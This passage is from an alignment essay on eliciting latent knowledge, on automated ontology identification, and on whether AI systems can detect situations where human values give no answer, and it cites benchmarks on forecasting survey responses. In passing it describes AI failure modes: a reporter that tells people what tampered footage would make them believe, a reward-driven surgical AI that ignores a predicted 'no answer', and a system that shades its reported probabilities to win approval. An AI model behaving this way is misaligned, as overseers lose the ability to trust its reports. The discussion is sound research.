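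The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues would therefore like to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only for simple plans. For those plans, a reporter that accurately translates the predictor's calculations gives the same answers as one that imitates what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool the person, so the developers can't tell from the training examples which reporter they have trained.

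The approach is attractive partly because questions about the diamond are factual. If people could get honest factual answers about a plan, they could judge it by their own values, and nobody would have to teach those values to the machine. Flint, Shimi and Miles doubt that facts and values stay separate once the plans become strange enough.

### Conservative and helpful boundaries

Let C be a set of cases in which a question has an objective yes-or-no answer, and T the cases in C where the true answer is yes. The easy set E contains cases that people answer without error and can recognise as easy. B is the set of cases to which the reporter answers yes, which Flint and his co-authors call its decision boundary. They define two properties:

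- B is conservative if B ⊆ T. The reporter never says yes when the true answer is no, though it may say no when the true answer is yes.
- B is helpful relative to E if it contains at least one case outside E.

A reporter that always says no is conservative but not helpful. One that always says yes is helpful but, in general, not conservative.

An "automated ontology identifier" is a procedure that takes a suitable predictor and labelled examples from E, and always returns a reporter with both properties. An ontology here is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world. Soares illustrates the difficulty with a system trained to make diamond, using labels that count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. It now has to work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon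 atoms the labels referred to.

A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its internal values would give a conservative and helpful boundary. Flint and his co-authors do not define "simple". They include this condition to make the identifier's task fair, since it guarantees that such a function exists.

### Repeating the step

Suppose the vault has 20 actuators that are either on or off. There are 1,048,576 possible settings, and people can judge the 21 that use at most one actuator. An identifier would let the developers proceed as follows:

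1. Start with E₀, the 21 easy settings, and B₀, those among them that keep the diamond in the vault.
2. Train a predictor and run the identifier. The resulting boundary B₁ is helpful, so it contains at least one setting outside E₀. It is also conservative, so the diamond really does stay in the vault under that setting.
3. Combine B₀ and B₁. Neither contains a wrong yes, so their union doesn't either. Add the newly answered cases to the training examples, which gives a larger easy set E₁.
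4. Train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and repeat with E₁ in place of E₀.

If the developers can find a suitable predictor whenever a yes case is still missing, the process can stop only when B = T. The reporter then answers every question in C correctly, although people supplied only 21 of the answers.

Flint and his co-authors intend this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, not as a recommended method. They find it hard to believe that so few labels could yield so much, so they conclude that the identifier probably cannot exist. But they looked for a contradiction and found none, and they say they have no formal impossibility result.

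They also did not prove that the process ever finishes. A reader commenting on their argument imagined a classifier that handles only short essays. It learns to ignore one trailing space, then two, then three. Every round settles new cases, but even after infinitely many rounds the classifier can do little more than ignore trailing spaces. Flint and his co-authors accepted that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as settling a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. At 10% per round, less than 1% would be left after 44 rounds.

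### From concepts to goals

The second half of their argument is informal, and it applies directly to detecting underdefined situations:

1. People think with a limited number of concepts, because the world contains far more detail than they can track.
2. When an unfamiliar case turns up, there is usually more than one reasonable way to adjust a concept, and people choose among these ways according to their goals.
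3. An identifier must either keep extending a concept or stop somewhere.
4. If it keeps extending the concept, it has to do so in the way people would choose, which requires knowing their goals.
5. If it stops, it must recognise that a scenario contains something that would make people revise their concepts if they grasped it. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so recognising this also requires knowing those goals.
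6. The training examples were answers to factual questions about ordinary cases, so they contained no information about goals.

Flint and his co-authors conclude that no identifier could give its safety guarantee on the basis of such examples alone.

They use a paragliding event to illustrate how people adjust concepts. The organisers had listed pilots as licensed or unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. Everyone knew the facts, but the organisers still had to decide how to classify the newcomer. The pilot belonged with the unlicensed if the list was meant to satisfy the law, but with the licensed if it was meant to show who needed supervision.

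The claim about goals is too strong for some revisions. When physicists learned that atoms have nuclei, "six protons" was the obvious successor to "carbon atom", and a system could predict that without knowing why anyone wanted diamonds. But goals can matter even here, because carbon-14 also has six protons and is radioactive. Someone buying a diamond for a ring wouldn't want one made of carbon-14, though someone who needed a radiation source would.

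### The mirrored diamond and the mirrored dog

Flint and his co-authors use two examples of the same geometric change to explain why stopping in the right place is hard. In the vault's training examples, the diamond lies in various positions and at various angles, so the reporter learns that moving or rotating a diamond makes no difference. Then the AI finds a plan that turns the diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. It is still a diamond, and its owner has lost nothing.

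Now suppose a surgical robot has to answer "Is the dog healthy?" It has also learned that position and angle don't matter. One of its plans would mirror the dog's whole body. The organs would work and the dog would seem well. But many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirrored body cannot use the forms found in food on Earth, so the dog would starve. If the dog's owner had never heard of handed molecules, even an autopsy would not explain the death.

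A statistical novelty detector might flag both mirrorings or neither. Flint and his co-authors want a detector that flags only the dog. It would have to detect when a case is what they call "out of distribution with respect to our values", meaning that it differs from the examples in a way that matters to what people care about.

The diamond and the dog are not an ideal pair of examples, because a perfect diamond crystal is identical to its mirror image. A system that knew some physics could see that mirroring would greatly change the dog but not the diamond. Quartz is a better example because it has left-handed and right-handed forms, which rotate polarised light in opposite directions. A collector would hardly mind if someone mirrored a quartz crystal, but it would matter to an engineer who had built the crystal into an optical instrument. The physical change is the same for both people,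 and only their goals determine whether it matters.

The dog's case is also not underdefined, because nobody is undecided about whether their pet should starve. If the owner had thought to ask whether the dog could eat, the answer would have settled the matter. The example shows that a system needs to know which consequences people would want to hear about. The case would be underdefined if the surgeons had mirrored the dog to cure an otherwise fatal disease, and one company had promised to supply mirrored food for life. The owner could then know all the facts and still be unsure whether it is right to save an animal by making it depend on a single company. A detector could flag this only if it connected the food supply with something people care about, and it couldn't learn that connection from examples labelled "healthy" or "not healthy".

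### What follows from the examples alone

One commenter thought that the easy set might be enough to show a system when to stop. In many cases, it seems perfectly clear what it means for the diamond to be in the vault, even though people can't tell whether it is. Flint and his co-authors replied with the example of the mirrored dog. The commenter agreed that some cases have no clear answer, but held that every set of examples has a kind of closure, which contains at least the cases that follow logically from the examples. A reporter that stayed within this closure would be safe without knowing anything about values. For instance, a predictor that can tell the diamond is in the left half of the vault can safely answer that it is in the vault.

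This objection shows that a safe reporter doesn't need to know why it is stopping. It can stop simply because it can't infer anything more. But it would then give the same "no" when the diamond is gone, when the diamond is present but nothing proves it, and when the question has lost its meaning. As a detector of underdefined situations, it would miss none, but it would raise a false alarm about nearly everything new.

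Another reader returned to the paraglider example and imagined an easy set in which every pilot was either both licensed and experienced or neither. A learner that tested for inductive ambiguity would decline to judge a pilot who was licensed but inexperienced, or the reverse. But the reader conceded that if the unlicensed beginners were called John, Sarah and Kelly, their names would separate the two groups just as well. The learner would then need some bias towards natural concepts, or it would also refuse to judge a licensed and experienced pilot called John. Flint and his co-authors replied that some kind of out-of-distribution detection is desirable, but again asked how the system would learn which differences matter.

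People do learn concepts from a few examples, and Soares suggests studying how. Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011), whose work he cites, ask why a child who sees three kinds of horse takes the word "horse" to mean all horses and nothing else. Suppose there are 100 animals, of which 10 are horses, and one of those is a Clydesdale. If someone picks each example at random from the animals the word covers, and may pick the same one twice, then the probability of any particular three is

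P(examples | word) = (1 / number of animals covered)³.

This is 1 in a million for "all animals" and 1 in 1,000 for "all horses", so the examples strongly favour "all horses". But for "all horses except Clydesdales" it is 1 in 729, which is slightly higher. The child rejects that meaning because people rarely have a common word for such an odd category. She already knew something about which distinctions people find worth naming. Flint and his co-authors are right that this knowledge isn't in the three examples, but a learner can get it elsewhere.

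### Steering towards clear cases

Another commenter asked why a reporter that answers the easy questions and a few hard ones should be able to keep improving forever. Flint and his co-authors replied that anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that there is a true answer, that the reporter generalises, or that it remains safe. They thought it was hard to deny any of these without also giving up on the identifier.

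The commenter denied that a true answer exists in every case. If a machine takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, people can leave open whether it is the same diamond. The reporter needs to recognise easy cases, solve some hard cases that have clear answers, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner can then look for a plan that gets a definite yes. For example, people can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without first deciding which of all possible arrangements of molecules count as people.

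This is a good reply because it makes the detector's task much easier. The detector only has to stay inside the defined range, without finding its edge, and many false alarms are acceptable. The commenter admits that there may be no test for whether a case is truly ambiguous, and the proposal doesn't need one. But the reporter must never classify an unclear case as clear. A reporter that had never encountered the problem of handed molecules might classify the mirrored dog as a hard but clear yes. The contented servants would get through in the same way.

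Caution also has drawbacks. Flint and his co-authors point out that developers could forbid very sophisticated plans, but their system would then be less competitive than those of less careful developers. And in some situations every option is unclear. The dying dog's owner, for example, may be left with a question she can't answer whichever treatment the surgeons choose.

### Which cases were meant to count

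One reader noticed that the set C seems to change meaning during the argument. At first it contains only cases where the question has an objective answer. Flint and his co-authors allow an identifier to reject questions that are too vague, and their problem cases include a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. Later they treat the end point of the process as a machine that can answer even when the meaning of "diamond" or "vault" depends on human purposes.

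If C excludes the unclear cases, a reporter that answers everything in C is impressive but not paradoxical, because it never has to extend a concept in a way that depends on goals. If C includes them, we have no reason to expect that developers can always find a suitable predictor, so the process may stop early. Either way, repeating the process does not show that an identifier is impossible.

Flint and his co-authors anticipated that people would try to limit the identifier to familiar cases. They answered that anyone who claims the guarantee also holds for unfamiliar cases still has to explain how that is possible without knowledge of values. Limiting the guarantee to clear cases avoids this paradox, but someone then has to decide which cases are clear. For the diamond, a developer can exclude dust and molecular reassembly by hand. For an AI that invents its own plans, nobody can list the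 exclusions beforehand, so the system still has to recognise unclear cases by itself.

### Where the information comes from

Several commenters objected that repeating a process cannot create information. When a system adds its own conclusions to its training data, it learns nothing that the original data did not already imply. The "knows what it knows" learner, which answers only when all its surviving rules agree, is an example. Suppose three rules fit the 21 easy settings. The first predicts that the diamond stays in the vault as long as no more than 3 actuators are on, and the other two set the limit at 5 and 10. All three predict that the diamond stays in the 1,330 settings with two or three actuators on, so the learner says yes to those. If one of the rules is true, the learner's boundary is both conservative and helpful. The developers then add the 1,330 new answers to the examples.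 Every rule had already predicted these answers, so adding them eliminates no rules, and the second round produces no new answers.

Flint and his co-authors replied that they share the intuition that repetition should not work, and that this intuition was their main reason for writing. But they think the objection leaves open how much the examples already imply. Many rounds might amount to one long calculation that works out what the examples imply, as a proof does with its axioms. Each round can also use a new predictor trained on other sensor data, which adds information. If the sensors record only vaults and actuators, however, that information would teach the system more about what happens to a diamond and nothing about what its owner wants.

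Other commenters doubted that any reporter could be perfectly safe. If half of the million or so settings keep the diamond in the vault, and each new answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the finished set will contain about 512 errors. Flint and his co-authors agreed that expecting perfect accuracy is unreasonable and suggested requiring several reporters to agree. A reader pointed out that this fails if the reporters share their errors, as ensembles of reward models often do. Flint and his co-authors proposed giving each reporter a different kind of sensor, such as a camera, a laser scanner or a microphone. This helps if a lens is dirty, but not if all the reporters have the wrong concept of health, because the mirrored dog also sounds healthy.

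Another suggestion was to make the system less confident the further it moves from its original examples, instead of having it treat its own conclusions as equal to human answers. This removes the paradox, and the system would eventually stop. But the system needs a measure of distance that puts a mirrored dog far from an ordinary one and a turned dog close to it, which again requires some knowledge of which changes matter.

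### When the learner has also read about people

These objections refute the idea that one safe step beyond the examples leads to unlimited steps, but not the simpler claim that a system cannot pick out the differences that matter without information about what matters to people. The care-home robot's engineer used such information when she added a feature for what the resident was refusing. The quartz example suggests that better physics would not replace this information, because the collector and the engineer agree on every physical fact but disagree about whether to stop.

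This makes detection impossible only if the system has no other source of information about values. Flint and his co-authors deliberately assumed it had none, because they wanted to see whether a machine could learn human concepts from a narrow set of factual answers. The assumption does not hold for a model trained on a large amount of human writing, including veterinary manuals, complaints, court judgments and stories about pets, which contain a great deal about what people want for their dogs. Soares had already observed that a system with a good enough model of humans may have the data to deduce that people care more about brains than about breezes. Flint and his co-authors similarly think that a computer copy of a human mind could reasonably extend people's concepts for them, because it would share their values.

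A model can have this information and still not use it. Soares expects the hard part to be designing a system that uses its information about people in exactly the right way. For example, the reporter that imitates a person could have a great deal of information about dog owners, correctly predict that they would see a lively animal and call it healthy, and wrongly answer yes. To catch the problem, the system would have to combine the information that the dog cannot digest its food with the information that the owner would want to be told.

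## Could an AI predict that people would say they have no answer?

A model that has read a great deal about dog owners might be able to predict what an owner would say if someone explained a change to her dog, instead of working out for itself which changes matter. If the prediction was "I honestly don't know", the model would have found an underdefined situation without resolving any moral question or measuring how far the situation lies from its training examples.

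### An early version of the argument

The argument goes back to a comment on Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. The page retells the story of the tank classifier and discusses how to design an algorithm that would detect, as a person shown the same photographs would, that the user "could have been trying to communicate more than one plausible idea". One suggestion is to borrow from the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners work out what speakers mean from what they choose to say.

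In the comment, which Arbital credits to him, Paul Christiano wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could infer what was going on. For example, it could predict what a person would say when shown two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar picture. He concluded that the difficulty seemed to lie in the system's motivation, not its ability to learn. His first instinct was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification.

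In Christiano's example the user has an answer, because they know whether they meant tanks. To cover cases where people have none, the argument needs three premises:

1. The model can predict how people would respond to a situation, including when they would say "I can't say".
2. Those responses show where people's values give no defined answer.
3. The model will act on the prediction, for instance by stopping, asking, or choosing a cautious option.

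If all three hold, detection requires little beyond general ability and improves as models do. But a model could mispredict the reply, the reply could reveal little about the person's values, or the model could correctly detect the situation and proceed anyway.

An older dispute shows how easily people mistake the first premise for the whole argument. In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, recalls criticising Bill Hibbard's proposal for a superintelligent machine that would recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky had predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the machine would be better at recognition than people are, so such pictures would certainly not fool it. That may be true, but a machine can tell a molecular picture from a happy person and still have a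 goal that the picture satisfies.

### Five possible replies

A reward model learns from clicks on A or B. The prediction argument needs a richer target. Let Y be the reply a person would give, with five possible values:

- A: she prefers A.
- B: she prefers B.
- =: she finds them equally good.
- ∅: she has no answer.
- ?: she needs more information.

For each value y, the model returns a probability q(y | x, c), where x is the situation and c is the condition under which a person answers, such as what she knows and how long she has thought about the situation.

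For a group of people, these probabilities are the shares who would give each reply. They therefore distinguish people who firmly disagree with each other from people who are indifferent and people who cannot say, even though the pooled clicks of these three groups look the same.

For one person, the probabilities describe what the model does not know about her. Suppose it gives one dog owner 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and another 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.9 for ∅. The first owner has a firm view that the model cannot guess, so it should ask her. Asking the second will probably get it nowhere. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

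H = −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y),

which is 1 bit for the first owner and 0.57 bits for the second. The model is more certain about the owner who has no answer. A detector that looked only for uncertainty in the learner would pick out the wrong owner.

### The same owner under four conditions

Take the owner whose dying dog can survive only with a mirrored body and one company's mirrored food. Option A is to operate and option B is to let the dog die without pain. A good model of the owner might return these invented probabilities:

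| What the owner knows when someone asks her | A | B | = | ∅ | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the operation will cure the dog | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Also that it will need mirrored food | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Also who makes the food and how likely they are to stop | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| The same facts, after a month of thinking | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

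In the first row, the model predicts her reply correctly and detects nothing, because she does not know the fact that would make her hesitate. In the second, she wants more information, so it is unclear whether her values settle the choice. In the third, she has the information and still cannot choose. This fits the definition of an underdefined situation, which concerns a person's current values.

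The last row is harder to interpret. She will probably reach a decision, but the model cannot predict which one. She may be working out what her values already imply, through reasoning the model cannot predict, or the result may depend on whom she talks to. The model can check by predicting her decision under more specific conditions. Suppose it predicts 0.70 for A and 0.05 for B if she speaks to her vet first, but 0.10 for A and 0.65 for B if she speaks to her sister first. If both orders are equally likely, the average is the last row of the table, and most of the apparent uncertainty comes from the order of the two conversations. In that case her present values do not settle the choice, even though she would probably end the month with a definite opinion whichever person she spoke to first.

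A model could find such gaps even where everyone would give an answer. In the 1950 survey about communist journalists, people gave definite answers, but those answers depended on the order of the questions. A model that could predict the results for both orders would have found this. It could also apply the small-improvement test by predicting whether a $500 raise would settle the choice between nursing and the cello.

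These checks make the second premise more plausible, because they do not depend on people admitting that they have no answer. They also make the first premise harder to satisfy. A person could hear ten considerations in over 3.6 million orders, so the model would have to choose which orders to try, and its predictions would have to be accurate for conversations that nobody has had.

### Which reply should count?

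Even a perfect set of predictions does not show which prediction to use. In an essay on inferring people's goals, Christiano supposes that developers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that using this table to work out what the person wants remains a wide-open problem.

The table would contain the owner's mistakes as well as her values. It would include her uninformed "yes" and her later hesitation, both correct predictions, but nothing in it would mark the "yes" as a mistake. An AI that copied her perfectly would do no better than she does. To do better, it needs a model of her errors, and measuring predictive accuracy doesn't reveal which parts of her behaviour are errors. Christiano suspects that cognitive science is less likely to solve this problem than to lead to the answer "Your question wasn't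 well defined."

Detection may be easier than the task he describes. An AI that pursues the owner's goals needs to know what they are, while a detector needs only to notice that no reasonable way of asking her produces a stable answer. It still has to exclude unreasonable ways of asking. Suppose no one makes mirrored food. The owner would agree to the operation if she were uninformed and refuse if she were informed, but this disagreement does not make the case underdefined, because the uninformed reply should not count.

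One way to choose the facts is to also predict whether the owner, if she learned a fact later, would say that someone should have told her before she answered. She would say so about the food, but presumably not about the colour of the surgeon's gloves. This method uses her own judgement of what matters, so nobody has to write a list. However, it does not settle how long she should reflect or whose arguments she should hear.

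A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that when a person's preferences are undefined or highly uncertain, an AI should by default maximise the person's agency, even if that predictably satisfies their preferences less well. For the dog, that might mean keeping it comfortable for as long as possible and leaving the decision to the owner. The owner's reply then matters less, but the AI must still recognise that the default applies.

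### Who is the user?

A reply to Christiano on Arbital, probably by Yudkowsky, raised a different objection. If a system is using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", it can't assume, each time it makes a basic induction, that it has already solved that problem.

Suppose a household robot has learned from a woman who gives it feedback on a tablet. Its data fit both the rule that the user is this woman and the rule that the user is whoever holds the tablet. One day her grandson picks it up. The robot could try to settle the matter by predicting what the user would say, but it would first have to decide whose reply to predict. The woman would say that she is the user and the grandson might say that he is, so the prediction would support whichever rule the robot had used to choose between them.

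The word "wants" has the same problem. Whenever the woman wanted something during training, she also pressed a button. If the robot equates wanting with pressing, it may predict her presses perfectly and learn nothing about the days when she presses because she has to press something.

Christiano agreed. He said a system can use earlier, easier inferences to guide later, harder ones, but its designers would at least have to think hard about how this bootstrapping works and how confident they are in the earliest inferences. Suppose the robot has to identify people, then speech, then its user, then what the user wants, and finally whether she would have an answer. If each step is 95% reliable given that the earlier ones were right, all five are right about 77% of the time. Even a perfect last step would raise this only to about 81%, the reliability of the first four steps combined.

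### What pretrained language models change

The Arbital objection is strongest against a system that learns about its user and its task at the same time, from few examples. Developers now usually start with a language model already trained to predict a vast amount of human text. Before assistant training, the model can use words such as "user", "want" and "undecided" much as people do, so it does not have to learn from tablet recordings that grandmothers and grandsons are different people.

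In a later forum exchange about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, participants discussed one of Yudkowsky's old examples, in which an AI compares two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. Yudkowsky had asked how the AI would know that this was worth mentioning, when every plan has countless effects. A critic replied that GPT-3 already understood enough of what people care about to pick out such consequences. Another participant agreed about GPT-3 and expected AIs to learn a fairly good concept of what people want, but thought it would probably be closer to what people think they want than to what they would want if they were more like the people they wished to be. If so, an AI would predict the dog owner's first reaction better than her view after a month.

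Predicting text can also differ from predicting people. Commenters on *Alignment*, a post about telling an AI to do what its user would have wanted, discussed how a language model trained only to predict text responds to requests. Most text about why there are infinitely many primes is correct, so a likely continuation is usually correct too. But nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprints for one on the internet are fictional or wrong. If asked for blueprints, a model that predicted internet text perfectly would produce another convincing fabrication.

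Owners of mirrored dogs likewise appear only in fiction and thought experiments. A text predictor asked what such an owner would say might answer as a character in a story would, and characters usually have to decide something for the plot to continue. Later training can reduce this tendency, and hesitation over a sick pet, unlike fusion engineering, appears in many true accounts. The predictions are likely to be worst for the strangest cases, where nobody has recorded a real reply.

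In the discussion below *Implications of automated ontology identification* (Flint, Shimi and Miles, 2022), a reader pointed out that image generators produce new faces without producing things that are not faces. Another replied that the same model may be bad at judging images. If its probabilities are used as a test for faces, many images that look nothing like a face can pass as long as they contain little noise. Similarly, a language model that writes a convincing paragraph of indecision could assign the wrong probability to a particular owner being undecided.

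The rest of the Arbital objection concerns whether the system's behaviour is linked to the right concept. A forum participant gave the example of asking an AI to optimise a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. In unfamiliar conditions, the AI's concepts of a company and of acceptance might differ from theirs. If it counted people as accepting a plan once they were too tired to object, it could predict their replies accurately and still miss that they had no answer.

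### A chicken described as a fellow

A prediction also depends on the description the model receives. The model can estimate how people would reply if they knew only that description, but the detector needs to predict how they would reply if they could inspect the situation and ask about it. If the description leaves out the feature that would make people hesitate, even perfect predictions of their replies to it will not reveal the problem.

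Armstrong pressed this point in a 2026 post on what he calls value generalisation. He divides the way people handle a new case into three steps. They recognise that it does not fit their standard concepts, find concepts that might apply (or form a new one), and then weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the last step because they can draw on philosophical writing to compare how different value systems would judge a case. But their analysis is useful only if they start with the relevant concepts. A speaker can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central features and dwelling on secondary ones.

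Armstrong regards recognising a misfit as a separate skill. People keep using it during an argument, which is why they sometimes stop to dispute a term or ask for details. He believes they do this half instinctively and cannot fully explain how. He also thinks the skill would be very valuable in an AI, even if the AI only stopped and called a person when it noticed a misfit.

Armstrong's example adapts an old anecdote in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave a disguised version to Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2026. In his prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener, A, grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and says that B is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, says that B fits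 the description and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who is correct.

The model agreed with C, arguing that B satisfied the definition and that a definition excluding anyone small, pale or slow would exclude real people. It mentioned Plato and Diogenes and advised A to look for a plucked bird instead, without considering that B might be one.

This is an anecdote about one prompt and one model. Armstrong does not report repeated trials or how people answered the same prompt. He concedes that "fellow" often means a human being and that the prompt was misleading, but says this was the point. Many readers would probably also have taken B for a man. If so, the model gave the reply that people would give to the description, and the error came from the difference between d(s) and s. The best reply may still have been "?". A fairer test would give people and models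 a range of such prompts, some about chickens and some about men, and count how often each group asked what B was.

A commenter objected that the model had much less information than the spectators in the story. The commenter estimated that the phrase "a featherless biped" carries about 83 bits, while anyone who looks at the bird receives vastly more. On this view, the model needs better input, not a new skill. Armstrong agreed that a trained system for describing scenes could solve this particular problem, but expected it to fail on some other one. He compared it to self-driving cars, which in his view still need human oversight because they do not generalise consistently to new situations. He also admitted that both sides can find support in the record, which can be read as skills improving until they are good enough or as patches that never fix the underlying fault.

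Another commenter asked whether developers could train models on transcripts of people reasoning about moral problems that were new to them. Armstrong thought such transcripts would help with weighing concepts. He doubted they would teach a model to spot a misfit, because he believed people don't do that by reasoning in words. He cited Klein's research on human expertise. A third participant agreed that language models generalise less well than people, but thought critics overestimate the difference.

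Armstrong may be right that people notice misfits before they can explain them, but people often put the misfit into words afterwards. They ask "What exactly do you mean by 'willing'?" or "What does it eat?", and a model can learn from text which questions tend to follow which descriptions. A model that predicted "?" for the contented servants, together with the question people would ask, would have a way to correct a bad description, though it would still need a person or a sensor to supply the answer. This would not help when a description left something out so smoothly that nobody would think to ask about it, as with the owner who had never heard of mirrored molecules.

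### From prediction to action

Christiano thought the difficulty lay in motivation, and Yudkowsky later came close to agreeing, at least about very capable systems. Yudkowsky has written that at no point since 1996 has he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict something as simple as whether a person will give a thumbs-up. He considers it much harder to make an AI's preferences depend on what it can predict. Armstrong's *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) makes the same distinction between an AI that knows which course of action people would consider best and one that follows it.

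Suppose the surgical AI receives a reward of 10 for completing an operation and 0 for referring the case to someone else. It may predict a 0.75 probability that the informed owner has no answer, but its reward doesn't depend on that prediction, so it operates. The developers could add a rule that it must refer any case in which the probabilities of ∅ and ? add up to more than 0.3. Under this rule, the AI refers the case if it uses the third row of the table, where the total is 0.77, but operates if it uses the first row, where the total is 0.05. The rule therefore works only if the developers also specify that the owner must know about the food.

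Training can undermine such a rule. If people rate referrals as unhelpful, and developers train the whole system on those ratings, the system can get higher ratings by reporting a lower probability of ∅, even though the owner's likely reply hasn't changed. Developers could reduce this risk by training the predictor only on people's actual replies, not on the ratings.

Some participants in the later debate thought language models had made the remaining problem much easier, because a designer can now write a short program that asks a language model what is good. A sceptic answered that an equally short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the AI could use all the AI's information at every step.

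A more technical objection is that a better understanding of people need not bring a better goal. The better a system understands the world, the less extra information it takes to specify any goal in terms of that understanding. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify "act on what people would say once they knew the facts" and 20 bits to specify "get approval". With a better model of the world, the figures might fall to 15 and 5. Both goals have become easier to specify, but the second still takes 10 fewer bits. If each bit saved makes training twice as likely to select a goal, training favours approval by 1,024 to 1 in both cases. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so the example shows only that this could happen.

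Another participant questioned the sharp division between predicting and preferring. Training can change how language models behave, and this participant knew of no evidence that such changes leave a model's motivations unchanged. Training a model to stop whenever it predicts "no answer" might therefore make its behaviour depend on that prediction, or it might teach the model to stop only when a case looks like those in its training. The model would behave the same way in either case on every dilemma the developers had thought to include.

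## Can language models predict where people disagree or cannot decide?

The prediction argument depends on a model being able to predict people's replies, including "I can't say". Researchers can test this by asking a model to predict how people answered a question, then comparing its predictions with the actual answers. This test doesn't measure the model's own answer, since a model may firmly choose one option and still correctly predict that people will split evenly.

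Nearly all of these experiments concern disagreement between people. A detector of underdefined situations needs to predict when people will be unable to choose, and ideally which people. Suppose 30 out of 100 dog owners would say that they cannot decide about the mirrored operation. A model that gives each owner a 30% chance of saying so predicts the group's proportion exactly, but it cannot tell which owners are undecided.

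### How to score a forecast

Suppose people split 50/50 between two options and the model forecasts 90/10. Let P be the people's distribution and Q the model's. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| = ½ (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.4.

This is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the forecast to come true. Cross-entropy instead penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to answers that people did choose:

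CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y) = −0.5 log₂ 0.9 − 0.5 log₂ 0.1 = 1.74 bits.

| People | Forecast | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.4 | 1.74 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same cross-entropy, although one forecast is perfect and the other is poor, so cross-entropy is hard to interpret without knowing how divided people were. Learning With Disagreements, a series of public competitions in forecasting human judgements, used cross-entropy in earlier rounds. The organisers replaced it with distance measures because it has several counterintuitive properties (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

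A detector also has to tell divisive questions from the rest. If a share p of people choose A, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90/10 split. Researchers compute the correlation between the forecast and actual variance over many questions. This measure doesn't depend on which answer is more popular, so a model that forecasts 90/10 when people split 10/90 scores as well as one that forecasts the split correctly.

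### Forecasts of survey answers

The broadest test so far is a benchmark of 20 data sets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, risky choices and moral dilemmas. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, had 45 language models forecast how groups of people answered. They scored each forecast by

S = 100 (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where U gives every option the same probability. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one no better than U scores 0. When people split evenly the denominator is zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole data set instead. If that average were 0.25, the 90/10 forecast in the example would score −60.

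The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models within a family generally did better, and across eight models the score correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Extra reasoning did not help, and Claude's score fell slightly to 39.5 when it was allowed to reason before answering.

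The most important result for detection is that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered models' scores on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after tuning. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more varied, and it vanished at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which for a question with two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues explain that tuning rewards a model for concentrating on one good answer, and so for ignoring others that people also give.

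Untuned models' advantage on these questions may be partly due to luck. A model with no information about a question might forecast a nearly even split, which will be right whenever people happen to be evenly divided. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options, and moved towards equal probabilities once researchers corrected for this. A model can therefore forecast an even split either because it has recognized that a question is divisive or because it has no information about it.

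*Beyond Averages* (2026) also found a loss of variety in a shopping survey. Several models reproduced which combinations of brand and promotion people found more attractive, with correlations above 0.85. But when the question was how much people would buy, no model matched the spread of human answers as well as a baseline that ignored the promotions. A model can therefore predict what most people prefer while misjudging how many people differ.

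Hu and colleagues also found that models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices, including a large set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Underdefined situations are more like these dilemmas than like stated opinions.

### Forecasts of disagreement between annotators

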